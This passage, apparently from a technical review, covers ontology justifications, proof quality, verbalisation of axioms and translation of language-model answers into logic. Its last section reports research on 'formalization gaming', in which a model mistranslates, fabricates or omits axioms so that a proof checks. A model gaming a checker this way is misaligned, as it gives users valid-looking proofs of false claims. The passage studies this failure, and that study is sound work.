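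1. The reasoner derives BP ⊑ BacterialInfection from a4, and labels it a4.
2. Using a5, it derives BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease, with the label a4 ∧ a5. The sign ∧ means "and".
3. It derives BP ⊑ ∃causedBy.Bacterium with the label a1, and Bacterium ⊑ Pathogen with the label a2.
4. Using a3, it combines these two and arrives at BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease again. An ordinary reasoner would ignore the repetition. The modified one extends the label to (a4 ∧ a5) ∨ (a1 ∧ a2 ∧ a3), where ∨ means "or".

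Baader and colleagues call the final label a pinpointing formula. It is true for exactly the sets of axioms that entail the conclusion, and the minimal sets that make it true are J1 and J2. The minimal sets whose removal makes it false are the six pairs from the hitting-set tree. One run of the reasoner therefore produces everything that the tree needed several runs to find.

However, the labels can become extremely long. The reasoner may also have to extend a label many times, so a process that normally takes polynomial time can take exponential time. Baader and colleagues therefore tried keeping the first label and ignoring all later derivations. This is fast and gives one set of axioms for each conclusion. The set may contain unnecessary axioms, which the deletion algorithm can then remove.

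They tested the shortcut on a version of Galen, a medical ontology with more than 4,000 axioms. The ordinary reasoner took about 14 seconds to derive over 27,000 subsumptions, and the version with labels took about 23 seconds. The resulting sets had an average of five axioms and a maximum of 31, and were 2.59% larger than the minimal ones. Removing the unnecessary axioms took another 21 milliseconds per set. When they ran the deletion algorithm on the whole of Galen, it took more than seven hours for a single conclusion about the renal artery.

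### From amputated fingers to amputated hands

SNOMED CT, a medical ontology with almost 380,000 axioms, was a much harder test. It was also known to wrongly imply that every amputation of a finger was an amputation of a hand. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn used this conclusion to compare methods in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (2008). The shortcut that had worked well on Galen ran out of memory after a few hours, and the deletion algorithm had not finished after 24 hours.

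A version based on binary search took 26 minutes. It splits the ontology in half and checks whether either half alone entails the conclusion. If one does, the search discards the other. If neither does, it searches each half in turn while keeping the axioms it still needs from the other. They estimate that this method needs about a hundred calls to the reasoner to find a justification of nine axioms in SNOMED CT.

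Baader and Suntisrivaraporn reduced the time to about half a second by first extracting the part of the ontology that could matter. Their method starts with the name of one class and collects further names from there. Whenever it has collected every name on the left of an axiom, it adds the axiom to the extracted part and collects the names on its right. Starting from BP in the pneumonia ontology, it gathers every axiom except a6, because it never collects the name GeneticDisease. For finger amputation, it reduced SNOMED CT to 57 axioms in 0.04 seconds. They proved that the extracted part contains every justification for every class that subsumes the starting class.

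The justification they found had six axioms, and a simplified version with four shows what went wrong:

- An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a "finger structure", meaning the finger or any part of it.
- An amputation of a hand is an amputation whose site is a "hand structure", meaning the hand or any part of it.
- Every finger structure is a proper part of the hand.
- Every proper part of the hand is a hand structure.

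It follows that losing a finger counts as losing a hand. With "injury" in place of "amputation", the same four axioms give a sensible conclusion, since an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. The fault is therefore in the definitions of the two amputations, which should refer to the entire finger and the entire hand. Pinpointing reduced the search from almost 380,000 axioms to six, but deciding which of the six were wrong took medical knowledge.

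Baader and Suntisrivaraporn sampled 0.5% of the classes in each top-level category of SNOMED CT and found that 78% of the justifications they computed had ten axioms or fewer, although some had more than 30. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to turn justifications into sentences. Among clinical findings, the justification was the only one in 63% of cases, so a program that prints one justification leaves out at least one other for more than a third of these conclusions.

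### How hard the search can get

A single justification is easy to find in EL, but finding all of them may be hopeless, simply because there can be too many. Baader and colleagues construct an ontology in stages to show this. At each stage i, it has three axioms:

- Bᵢ₋₁ ⊑ Pᵢ ⊓ Qᵢ
- Pᵢ ⊑ Bᵢ
- Qᵢ ⊑ Bᵢ

A proof can get from B₀ to B₁ through either P₁ or Q₁, and every later stage has two similar routes. With n stages, the ontology has 3n axioms and the conclusion B₀ ⊑ Bₙ has 2ⁿ justifications, so 20 stages give 60 axioms and more than a million justifications.

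Baader and colleagues proved that no algorithm can list all the justifications in time polynomial in the combined size of the ontology and the list, unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. The number of justifications is therefore not the only thing that can make listing them slow. Their proof applies when the user has marked some axioms as trusted, so that the search leaves them out of the justifications. They left open the case with no trusted axioms.

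Asking for just one justification with as few axioms as possible does not avoid the difficulty either. Baader and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a conclusion has a justification with at most n axioms, so a polynomial-time method for this would also imply P = NP. Their proof turns a known hard problem into a question about justifications. The known problem is again about hitting sets. Imagine that a hospital needs k different skills on a shift and wants to call in as few doctors as possible. An ontology can represent the problem as follows:

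- For every doctor P, there is an axiom A ⊑ P.
- If doctor P has skill Qᵢ, there is an axiom P ⊑ Qᵢ.
- One final axiom, Q₁ ⊓ … ⊓ Qₖ ⊑ B, requires all the skills together.

Any justification for A ⊑ B consists of the final axiom, one axiom P ⊑ Qᵢ for each of the k skills, and one axiom A ⊑ P for each doctor used. It therefore has k + 1 axioms plus one for each doctor, so the smallest justification gives the smallest team. None of these axioms uses ∃, so the problem is already hard in a logic simpler than EL.

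These results matter less in practice, because they concern the worst case and the justifications in Galen and SNOMED CT were mostly small. But they do mean that no program can always find the shortest explanation without taking far too long on some ontologies.

### Why a justification is not yet a proof

A justification lists premises but doesn't show how the conclusion follows from them. Working that out is trivial for J2 but takes slightly more thought for J1, because the reader has to notice that a disease caused by a bacterium is also caused by a pathogen.

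An example from Schlobach and Cornet shows how much a justification can leave out. Suppose someone has children, and none of those children has a child who is a lawyer or who is not a doctor. Then this person has a child all of whose children are rich or doctors. This conclusion follows from logic alone, without any axioms, so its justification is the empty set, even though most readers will need a moment to see why it holds. Schlobach and Cornet propose to explain it with one intermediate statement, that the person has a child all of whose children are doctors, which divides the argument into two fairly easy steps.

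Proofs supply such intermediate statements. Alrabbaa and colleagues define a proof as a network of statements that starts from axioms or logical truths and ends in a single conclusion. Every statement after the starting points follows from the ones that lead into it, and no statement depends on itself. The proof from J2 has three statements, a4, a5 and the conclusion. The proof from J1 can have five: its three axioms, the intermediate statement BP ⊑ ∃causedBy.Pathogen, and the conclusion.

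The definition does not limit how much a single step may do. A proof could go directly from a1, a2 and a3 to the conclusion, and it would be logically sound with only four statements. In this sense, every justification is a proof with one large step. Alrabbaa and colleagues accept such proofs and say that one can sometimes be the best explanation. How detailed a proof is depends on the reasoner's rules.

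Even with fixed rules, there is more than one way to measure a proof. Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Good Proofs for Description Logic Entailments Using Recursive Quality Measures*, compare three:

- **Size** is the number of statements, where each one counts once even if the proof uses it several times.
- **Tree size** counts a statement, together with everything that leads to it, each time the proof uses it.
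- **Depth** is the number of steps on the longest path from a premise to the conclusion. It roughly indicates how much a reader has to keep in mind at once.

One can prove A ⊑ B ⊓ ∃r.A from the axioms A ⊑ B and B ⊑ ∃r.A. The proof uses A ⊑ B twice, once to derive A ⊑ ∃r.A and once in the final step. Its size is four if A ⊑ B is counted once, and its tree size is five because A ⊑ B is counted each time it is used. Its depth is two.

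The difficulty of computing the best proof depends heavily on the measure. Once an EL reasoner has listed the possible steps, a program can find a proof of the smallest tree size or depth in polynomial time. It works upwards from the axioms, much as a route planner works outwards from a starting point, and records the best proof of each statement it reaches. This works because the tree size or depth of a statement's proof does not depend on the rest of the larger proof. With size, a statement already derived elsewhere in the proof adds nothing when it is used again, so the program has to consider combinations of proofs, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

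In their 2020 paper, Alrabbaa and colleagues also took 1,573 distinct reasoning tasks from ontologies in a competition for reasoners, and computed the proof with the smallest size and the proof with the smallest tree size for each task. In this dataset, the two proofs always used the same steps. Minimizing tree size is easier, so a developer can reasonably use that faster method and accept that it may occasionally miss the smallest proof.

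### Fewest axioms, fewest steps or easiest to follow

A minimal explanation is not always a good one, although Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's phrase "minimal entailment paths" suggests that it is. In the pneumonia example, the smaller explanation is the better one, since J2 has fewer axioms than J1, a smaller proof and medically sounder premises. But if a developer adds BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease as an eighth axiom, perhaps to save the reasoner some work, that axiom alone becomes the smallest possible justification, with no inference steps. It only restates the answer, that bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease.

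The number of axioms also depends on how people write them. A developer might combine a1, a4 and a7 into one axiom, which states that every case of bacterial pneumonia is a bacterial infection, is a lung disease and has a bacterium as a cause. The ontology would still entail the same things, but the justification through bacterial infections would now include the irrelevant information that pneumonia affects the lungs. Deleting the combined axiom would now be enough to break the conclusion, but it would also delete the correct statement about the lungs.

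Schlobach and Cornet solved this problem in their 2003 paper. After finding the relevant axioms, their method replaces each one with the most general version that still produces the conflict. This removes the parts that play no role. Later OWL researchers call a justification without superfluous parts "laconic". Trimming the combined axiom this way recovers a4 for one justification and a1 for the other.

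Minimising axioms and minimising proof steps can also lead to different explanations. Alrabbaa and colleagues illustrate this with a result about ELI, a logic that adds inverse relations to EL, so that an ontology can state what a bacterium causes as well as what causes a disease. For any number q, there is an ELI ontology whose length grows only polynomially with q, but in which every proof of A ⊑ B under the standard rules has a depth of more than 2^q. A larger ontology could contain these axioms and a second route from A to B, a chain of the form A ⊑ A₁, A₁ ⊑ A₂ and so on, with slightly more axioms than the first route. If q is large enough, a program that minimises axioms will choose the first route, despite its very long proof, while a program that minimises steps will choose the chain, which is much easier to follow.

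This case is artificial, but ease of understanding also differs from both measures in more ordinary cases. For the 2020 paper, Alrabbaa and colleagues compared proofs from ELK, a fast reasoner for EL, with proofs they built by "forgetting". Their method starts from a justification and eliminates the names that do not occur in the conclusion, usually one at a time. For J1, it could first eliminate Bacterium, which leaves BP ⊑ ∃causedBy.Pathogen and a3, and then eliminate Pathogen, which leaves the conclusion. The steps do not have to follow a fixed set of rules, so the method also works for logics in which no reasoner produces proofs.

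Most of the forgetting-based proofs were about as small as ELK's or smaller. Alrabbaa and colleagues also estimated how hard the proofs would be to understand by scoring each step with an existing model of justification difficulty, and the advantage over ELK shrank. When they compared only the hardest step in each proof, the proofs built with the forgetting tool LETHE scored worse than ELK's more often than better.

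The scores probably still understated the difficulty of the smaller proofs, because they rated each step separately. The LETHE proofs used 362 different patterns of inference, whereas a simplified version of ELK's rules has only seven. Readers will soon recognise every kind of step in ELK proofs, but they will keep meeting new ones in LETHE proofs. Alrabbaa and colleagues found ELK's simple rules clearly helpful in individual examples, and concluded that neither size nor the difficulty scores captured everything that makes a proof hard to follow.

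## Turning axioms and proofs into readable sentences

Most people who use a language model cannot read logical formulas, so even a proof made of familiar steps is useless to them if it is written that way. The method therefore needs a stage that turns formulas into sentences, which ontology researchers call verbalisation. A small change of wording at this stage can turn a valid proof into an invalid argument.

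### From a justification to a paragraph

Nguyen (2013), in *Generating Natural Language Explanations For Entailments In Ontologies*, describes a program that performs every step of turning an entailment into English text. Schiller, Schiller and Glimm, in *Testing the Adequacy of Automated Explanations of EL Subsumptions*, later adapted some of its rules and focused on shortening the text. The conclusion that bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease can illustrate their methods.

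The program first has to choose a justification. Nguyen's version builds a proof from each one and ranks the proofs by how easy readers should find them. J2, the justification through bacterial infections, would probably rank first because its proof is a single simple step. The proof from J1, which goes through bacteria and pathogens, needs a step of the same kind plus another. However, an easy proof from false axioms would rank as high as an equally easy proof from true ones.

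The next task is to order the axioms. Psychologists have found that people reason most easily from "every A is a B, every B is a C", where the shared term ends one premise and begins the next. Axioms a4 and a5 already have this form. Nguyen cites later experiments in which, when people saw the conclusion before the premises, as they do when a because-clause follows it, the order of the premises affected reading time but not accuracy.

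Order also affects how much readers have to remember. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) measures this by counting the axioms a reader must keep in memory while reading a proof from top to bottom. In J1, a3 should therefore come just before the step that uses it. If it came first, the reader would have to remember it while working through a1 and a2.

Sometimes a different order is better. A reader who sees "Every dragon rider rides a dragon" may assume that there are dragons, and then be confused if the next sentence is "Nothing is a dragon". In such cases, Nguyen's program puts the sentence that denies existence first.

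The program then adds intermediate conclusions. J1 is easier to follow if the program states, after a1 and a2, that bacterial pneumonia has a pathogen as a cause. J2 needs none.

Each formula now gets a sentence pattern. These are the patterns that Nguyen selected for four kinds of axiom in the pneumonia ontology:

| Axiom | Pattern | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| a4 | Every X is a Y. | Every bacterial pneumonia is a bacterial infection. |
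| a1 | Every X [relation] a Y. | Every bacterial pneumonia is caused by a bacterium. |
| a3 | Everything that [relation] a Y is an X. | Everything that is caused by a pathogen is an infectious disease. |
| a6 | No X is a Y. | No infectious disease is a genetic disease. |

Applied mechanically to J1, the patterns give a correct but tedious text:

> Every bacterial pneumonia is caused by a bacterium. Every bacterium is a pathogen. Therefore, every bacterial pneumonia is caused by a pathogen. Everything that is caused by a pathogen is an infectious disease. Therefore, every bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease.

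Finally, the program merges and shortens sentences. Schiller and colleagues use inference rules that combine two simple steps into one, leave out steps that they consider obvious, and avoid repeating a premise that the reader has just seen. In this style, the two explanations could become:

- **J1:** Bacterial pneumonia is caused by a bacterium, which is a pathogen. Everything caused by a pathogen is an infectious disease. Therefore, bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease.
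- **J2:** Since bacterial pneumonia is a bacterial infection, and every bacterial infection is an infectious disease, bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease.

Schiller and colleagues found that shortening an explanation can make its reasoning invalid. One of their explanations had to show that a disease of the oesophagus is a disease of the digestive system. The ontology defines a digestive disease as a pathological condition located in part of the digestive tract, so any condition that fits this description is a digestive disease. The shortened version left out the words "defined as", so it implied only that every digestive disease is such a condition, not the reverse. The final step then had the same form as "A dog is an animal, and a cat is an animal, so a cat is a dog". They noticed the mistake while running a study with seven readers and corrected the pattern.

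Nguyen begins explanations by saying that a statement "follows because the ontology implies" something else. A checker for language models could well adopt this wording, since readers who see only "because" may mistake the ontology's reasons for the model's own.

### "Only", "some" and exact numbers

A sentence can match its axiom word for word and still mislead. The most misleading word is "only", the usual translation of ∀. The expression ∀hasRating.FourStarRating denotes the things whose ratings are all four-star ratings, including things that have no ratings, but in ordinary English "It has only four-star ratings" implies that it has some ratings.

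In Nguyen's example, this difference leads to the conclusion that every person is a movie. The ontology defines a good movie as "anything that has only four stars as ratings". People have no ratings, so they meet the definition, and two further axioms imply that every good movie is a movie. Another axiom makes anything with a rating a movie, so everything is a movie. To make the error visible, Nguyen's program adds an explanation that the definition covers anything that has no rating at all or has only four stars as ratings.

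The word "some", which many systems use for ∃, is less dangerous but can also mislead. "At least one" is clumsier but safer, because that is what ∃ means. "Caused by some bacteria" suggests several bacteria, and "some patients recovered" usually implies that others did not, but ∃ implies neither.

Numbers cause trouble when it is unclear what they count. An OWL axiom with "exactly two" usually limits only the things that fit the description after the number, so a woman with exactly two daughters may also have sons. A writer trying to make the sentence flow can easily write that she has exactly two children, both daughters, which rules out sons.

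### How well readers follow the result

Matthew Horridge and colleagues found justifications in real ontologies that even OWL experts could not understand without further help. Nguyen says the axioms about movies form one such justification. Horridge's group also proposed a difficulty score for justifications, which adds up weighted features such as the number and types of axioms. Nguyen objects that the group chose the weights partly by intuition, and that the score mostly measures how complicated the axioms look. Nguyen also criticises the group's test of the score for not controlling for people who tend to answer yes.

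Nguyen instead measured the difficulty of single inferences. More than 100 people, recruited online, read premises with invented words in place of real terms and judged whether a conclusion followed. Nguyen collected about 50 answers for each of 51 inferences. The conclusion always followed, so each problem had a second, very easy question to catch people who answered carelessly.

For a simple chain such as the one in J2, 80% of the answers were correct, compared with 4% for the hardest inference. That inference concludes from a definition with "only" that things without any relevant relation also fit the definition, as unrated things do in the movie example. A program that measures difficulty by counting axioms would score this step as very easy, since it has one premise.

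In a separate study, Nguyen tested different wordings on 45 people. For classes that an ontology declares equivalent, meaning that they have the same members, readers judged 89% of the test statements correctly with "Every X is a Y; every Y is an X" and 78% with "An X is anything that is a Y". For classes with no members in common, "No X is a Y" did somewhat better overall than "Nothing is both an X and a Y" (68% against 62%).

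However, this study's results for one inference suggest a problem for explanations of wrong answers. If every X is a Y and every X is a Z, but no Y is a Z, then there are no Xs. A reasoner uses this pattern to refute the claim that bacterial pneumonia is a genetic disease. With the wording "No Y is a Z", only 21 of the 45 readers accepted that nothing is an X. With "Nothing is both a Y and a Z", 29 did. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to rely on the wording that did best overall. Leaving out the strange conclusion that there is no bacterial pneumonia would probably help even more. A checker could instead write: "Bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease, and nothing is both an infectious disease and a genetic disease, so it cannot be a genetic disease."

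Readers were also more likely to reject a valid conclusion than to accept an invalid one. The wording study had about as many valid as invalid conclusions, and readers rejected valid ones 671 times and accepted invalid ones 430 times. Some users will therefore doubt an answer even when its explanation is logically correct.

Sentences are not the only way to present a proof. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, in *In the Head of the Beholder*, compared text with tree diagrams, in which branches lead from the premises to the conclusion. They ran four studies:

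- In the first, 16 students with some knowledge of logic read medical proofs in long and short versions. They rated the short ones as easier. When they ranked the formats, short trees came first and long text last.
- The second study had 101 participants and did not compare formats. It showed that a general test of reasoning ability predicted how well people did on tasks about proofs.
- In the third, 173 people saw both formats and ranked trees above text, but the format made no measurable difference to how well they answered questions about the proofs.
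- The fourth used easier proofs and showed each of its 108 participants only one format. It also gave no evidence that either format improved understanding.

The questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference, since the average score was 2.36 out of 12 in the third study and 2.30 out of 6 in the fourth. Even so, people's preferences are a poor substitute for testing what they understand. Preferences also vary. In a small study of proofs in an ontology editor, *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) concluded that the best way to generate a proof is often subjective.

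None of the four studies tested whether people understand more from a proof than from the bare justification. Alrabbaa and colleagues expect the choice between the two to have a larger effect than the format, but leave this to future work. The gap is important because, without such a test, it is unclear whether a proof's intermediate conclusions are worth the extra text.

### DeepOnto's rules and their limits

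DeepOnto, a software package that connects ontologies with language models, includes a verbaliser. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference*, designed it to turn axioms into test questions for language models. The verbaliser works recursively, splitting a formula into parts, putting the smallest parts into words and then combining the results.

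The package's paper, *DeepOnto* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this with FoodProduct ⊓ ∃derivesFrom.(InvertebrateAnimal ⊔ VertebrateAnimal), where ⊔ means "or". The verbaliser starts with the names of the classes and the relation. It joins the two animal classes into "invertebrate animal or vertebrate animal", puts "derives from" in front, and attaches the result to "food product". This gives "food product that derives from invertebrate animal or vertebrate animal", which is awkward but accurate.

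DeepOnto always gives the same formula the same phrase, but it handles only a small part of turning a justification into a paragraph. It puts classes into words, and a developer has to supply a template that joins two of these phrases into a sentence. It does not choose a justification, order axioms or add intermediate conclusions.

Its default settings also hide the difference between "some" and "only". DeepOnto's *Ontology Verbalisation* documentation shows that both words are left out unless the user asks for them. Without them, ∃derivesFrom.Cattle and ∀derivesFrom.Cattle both become "something that derives from cattle". The first requires at least one source that is cattle, while the second rules out non-cattle sources but doesn't require any source. Developers should always switch these words on for explanations.

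DeepOnto's rule for removing repetition causes another problem. If a formula applies the same relation twice, the rule merges the two parts. He and colleagues give the example of something that derives from cattle and derives from sheep, which the verbaliser rewrites as ∃derivesFrom.(Cattle ⊓ Sheep). This changes the class. A mixture of beef and lamb belongs to the original class, but the rewritten formula requires a source that is both a cow and a sheep. The same merger would be correct with "only", because if all the sources are cattle and all are sheep, every source is both.

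The English wording partly hides this error, because most readers will take "something that derives from some cattle and sheep" to mean a mixture, which is what the original formula meant. But the same wording is also used for formulas that do describe one thing with two properties, so readers have to guess which meaning applies.

DeepOnto does not handle all of OWL. The rules He and colleagues list have no pattern for exact numbers or for classes defined by listing their members.

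### When a language model rewrites the sentence

Text generated from templates often sounds unnatural. In *Automating generation of textual class definitions from OWL to English*, the generated definition of HeLa, a human cell line used in research, begins "A HeLa is all of the following" and continues with four items that each start with "something that". A language model could easily improve this wording, and some developers now use one for verbalisation. *Ontolearn* (Demir, Baci and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses a language model to put complex OWL classes into words.

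Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*. They generate multiple-choice questions from ontologies. To make the answer options readable, they use DeepOnto to produce a first version and the language model GPT-4.1 to smooth it. They also give the model each option's formula and instruct it to keep all names and express the formula's exact meaning.

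One of their examples concerns grain boundaries, the surfaces where crystals in a metal meet. The ontology describes a grain boundary with this axiom:

GrainBoundary ⊑ =2 memberOf.(Crystal ⊓ ∃hasRelationalQuality.AngleOfMisalignment)

The sign =2 means "exactly two", and the angle of misalignment is a property of the crystals. To create a wrong option, Vaidya and colleagues replaced "exactly two" with ∃, which gives a true but less precise description. DeepOnto turned this option into "something that member of crystal that has some relational quality angle of misalignment". GPT-4.1 began with "something that has some member that is a crystal" and then mentioned the angle in normal English.

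The new version is much easier to read, but it reverses the relation, so the boundary has a crystal as a member instead of being a member of one. Vaidya and colleagues also read the original axiom as saying that the boundary contains the crystal, so GPT-4.1 may have recovered what the ontology's developers meant. But in that case it silently repaired a badly named relation, and a user trying to find out why the ontology gave a strange result would never see the problem.

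The wording depends more on GPT-4.1 when a formula contains an exact number, because DeepOnto cannot phrase it. In one of the prompt's examples, DeepOnto returns an error message because the formula contains "exactly two", and the prompt tells GPT-4.1 to ignore the message and work from the formula alone. The prompt gives a pattern for such formulas, which begins "has exactly", but the model has to apply it itself.

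Vaidya and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, rate how well the sentences matched the logic. The averages were 4.32 out of 5 for an ontology of pizzas and 4.80 for each of the ontologies of materials science and human diseases. These scores are good, but they cover only the correct option in each question, so they exclude the reversed sentence about grain boundaries. A score of 3 means that the sentence weakens a constraint or is slightly misleading about it. An average of 4.80 could therefore include one such sentence in every ten, if all the others score 5.

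There is little human evidence to compare with these scores. A domain expert rated the overall quality of 20 materials science questions at 3.33 on average, while the model's average was 4.0. The two ratings of a question differed by 1.33 points on average, which is a lot on a five-point scale. Vaidya and colleagues leave measuring how smoothing affects quality to future work, so it is unknown how often GPT-4.1 corrected DeepOnto's mistakes and how often it added new ones.

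In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared templates with rewriting, although their explanations did not involve ontologies. For three models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages, they identified the parts of the passage that most influenced each answer. They then either put this evidence into a fixed template or had a language model rewrite it as a fluent sentence. To test the explanations, they asked another model to predict how the original model would answer a different question about the same passage. Explanations that inserted whole sentences into a template raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while the rewritten versions raised it by only about 2. This shows that text can become less informative as it becomes more fluent, although it does not show that people would learn less from a rewritten proof.

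When explanations must be logically exact, a sensible compromise is to limit what the model may change. It could correct grammar and replace awkward names with natural phrases, while the program keeps fixed wording for "only", "at least one", numbers and the direction of each relation. The result would still sound a little stiff, but that is acceptable if it keeps the proof valid.

### Translating the sentence back

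One way to check a sentence is to translate it back into logic and compare the result with the original axiom. This is easiest in a controlled language, a restricted form of English whose rules limit or remove ambiguity. Nguyen took most of the patterns in the pneumonia table from such languages, including Attempto Controlled English and OWL Simplified English. The designers of these languages wanted people to write ontologies in English as well as read them, so each sentence has to translate into an axiom.

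Controlled English also seems to help readers. Alrabbaa and colleagues cite an experiment in which people understood it significantly better than Manchester syntax, a notation for OWL that replaces symbols with English keywords. In another experiment they cite, Manchester syntax was no more effective than the symbols themselves, so readers apparently need whole sentences rather than keywords.

A sentence that a language model has rewritten freely is harder to check, because a program needs another language model to translate it back into a formula. A reasoner could then test whether the original formula and the new one imply each other. This would catch a missing "exactly two", since "at least one" does not imply it. It might not catch the reversed relation in the grain-boundary example. If the ontology contains memberOf but no relation for "has member", the second model may use memberOf,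 and the formulas will match although the sentence is wrong.

A successful back-translation also does not guarantee that people will understand the sentence. The definition of a good movie as "anything that has only four stars as ratings" translates back into the right axiom, but hardly anyone in Nguyen's study could see what follows from an axiom of this form.

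## Translating a model's answer into logic

A reasoner works only with formal statements, so a checker first has to translate the language model's answer into them. Researchers call this autoformalization, and they now mostly use language models for it. The reasoner's guarantee covers only the formal statements, so an inaccurate translation can result in a valid derivation of a claim that wasn't in the answer.

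*Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) divides formalization into two tasks. Ontology extraction chooses a vocabulary and fixes what each term means, and logical translation writes the formula in that vocabulary. The paper's example is "Every student passed some exam". A formula for this sentence can use a relation between students and exams, a single class of things that passed some exam, or grades as separate objects. All three versions are defensible, but the single-class version cannot record which exam a student passed. A checker with a ready-made ontology avoids most of ontology extraction because the ontology's developers have already chosen the vocabulary, but an answer may need a term they left out.

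### From a sentence to axioms

Suppose a model writes: "Pneumonia is an infectious disease, only bacteria cause it, and it is not genetic." Two of these claims are false. Lipoid pneumonia, which can result from inhaled oil, is not an infection, and viruses cause pneumonia too. To check the sentence against the seven-axiom ontology, a translator has to do the following:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** There are three here. The translator also has to replace "it" with "pneumonia", so that each claim makes sense alone.
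2. **Link each term to a class.** "Infectious disease", "bacteria" and "genetic" match InfectiousDisease, Bacterium and GeneticDisease. "Pneumonia" has no match, because the ontology has only BP, the class of bacterial pneumonia. The accurate choice is a new class, Pneumonia, which none of the axioms mention.
3. **Choose the relation and its direction.** The verb "cause" goes from the bacterium to the disease, but causedBy goes from the disease to its cause, so the translator has to reverse the order.
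4. **Choose the quantifier.** "Only" calls for ∀causedBy.Bacterium and, since it usually implies "some" in English, ∃causedBy.Bacterium as well.
5. **Place the negation.** The sign ¬ means "not", so ¬GeneticDisease is the class of everything that is not a genetic disease.
6. **Write the formal statements.**

The table compares an accurate translation with one that contains two easy mistakes. The second links "pneumonia" to BP, the nearest class available, and leaves out the part with ∀.

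| Claim | Accurate translation | Result | Inaccurate translation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia is an infectious disease. | Pneumonia ⊑ InfectiousDisease | Unknown | BP ⊑ InfectiousDisease | Follows from a4 and a5 |
| Only bacteria cause pneumonia. | Pneumonia ⊑ ∃causedBy.Bacterium ⊓ ∀causedBy.Bacterium | Unknown | BP ⊑ ∃causedBy.Bacterium | Follows from a1 |
| Pneumonia is not genetic. | Pneumonia ⊑ ¬GeneticDisease | Unknown | BP ⊑ ¬GeneticDisease | Follows from a4, a5 and a6 |

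With the inaccurate translation, the reasoner returns three valid derivations for an answer that is mostly false. The derivations are about bacterial pneumonia, whereas the claims in the answer are about pneumonia in general. The reasoner can neither confirm nor refute any of those claims when they are translated accurately.

The translator must make both mistakes for the reasoner to derive the claim about causes. If it chooses BP but keeps "only", the reasoner cannot derive the claim, because a case with both a bacterium and a virus as causes is compatible with all seven axioms. Replacing "only" with ∃ is an easy mistake to make, though, because EL has no ∀, and a translator that stays within the ontology's own logic might well settle for ∃ as the closest available quantifier.

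Translation errors can also make a correct answer look wrong. If the translator misses the word "not" and writes BP ⊑ GeneticDisease, the reasoner will refute it, and the user will see a valid argument against a claim that contradicts the model's answer.

English sentences often have no quantifier. "Bacteria cause pneumonia" does not mean that every bacterium does, but a translator that treats all plurals alike will write it that way. Even human annotators have had trouble with this. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) criticises the guidelines for MALLS, a widely used dataset of sentences and formulas. The guidelines allowed either "all" or "some" when a sentence had no explicit hint such as "every". For "A turtle has a shell and can swim", they allowed both "at least one thing is a turtle, has a shell and can swim" and "there is something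 that, if it is a turtle, has a shell and can swim". An "if" statement in logic is true whenever its condition is false, so the second formula is true as long as anything exists that is not a turtle.

### How often models get it right

Most tests of translation use first-order logic, a more general language than description logic. Brunello and colleagues gave four chat models a sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings. A solver, a program that checks whether formulas can be true together, then tested whether the model's formula was equivalent to a reference formula. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with correct translations for 94% of 159 textbook exercises and 80% of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a set of short logical stories written by experts. The other three models scored 84–85% on the exercises and 72–74% on FOLIO.

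These figures are probably too low for current models, because the four models tested are old and received no worked examples. Some of the apparent errors were also mistakes in FOLIO. The researchers checked 302 sentences that both OpenAI models had consistently got wrong and found that the reference formula was incorrect in 93.

But an answer usually contains several claims. If a model translates each claim correctly 94% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all three claims in the pneumonia sentence right only about 83% of the time. The test also supplied a short list of symbols for each sentence or story, so it is weak evidence of how well models link words to terms in a large ontology such as SNOMED CT, where one word may have several near matches. In their 2026 survey, Brunello and colleagues found no work that directly evaluates how well models choose a vocabulary.

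### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A model that both translates a problem and proves the result could in principle adjust the translation until the proof works. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) calls this "formalization gaming". Under the paper's definition, a translation counts as gaming, regardless of intent, if it is inaccurate and allows a proof that an accurate translation would not.

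They sort the possible errors into four categories, shown here with examples about pneumonia:

| Category | Errors it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Wrong connective, negation, quantifier, direction, scope, predicate, entity or order of arguments | "Every bacterial pneumonia is an infectious disease" becomes "Every infectious disease is a bacterial pneumonia". |
| Fabrication | An axiom that the text does not contain, or the conclusion itself as an axiom | To prove that pneumonia is contagious, the model adds the axiom "Pneumonia is contagious". |
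| Omission | A missing premise, or a missing condition within a premise | "Every bacterium that causes disease is a pathogen" becomes "Every bacterium is a pathogen". |
| Contradiction | Axioms that conflict, from which any conclusion follows | One axiom states that the patient has pneumonia, and another that the patient does not. |

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar dataset, Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The models wrote their axioms and proofs for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically.

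In the single-pass version, the model wrote the axioms, the conclusion and the proof together. Between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled in Lean, depending on the model, dataset and instructions. To encourage gaming, the researchers told the models to prove the same conclusion true in some runs and false in others. An accurate translation should allow at most one of these proofs. Some prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

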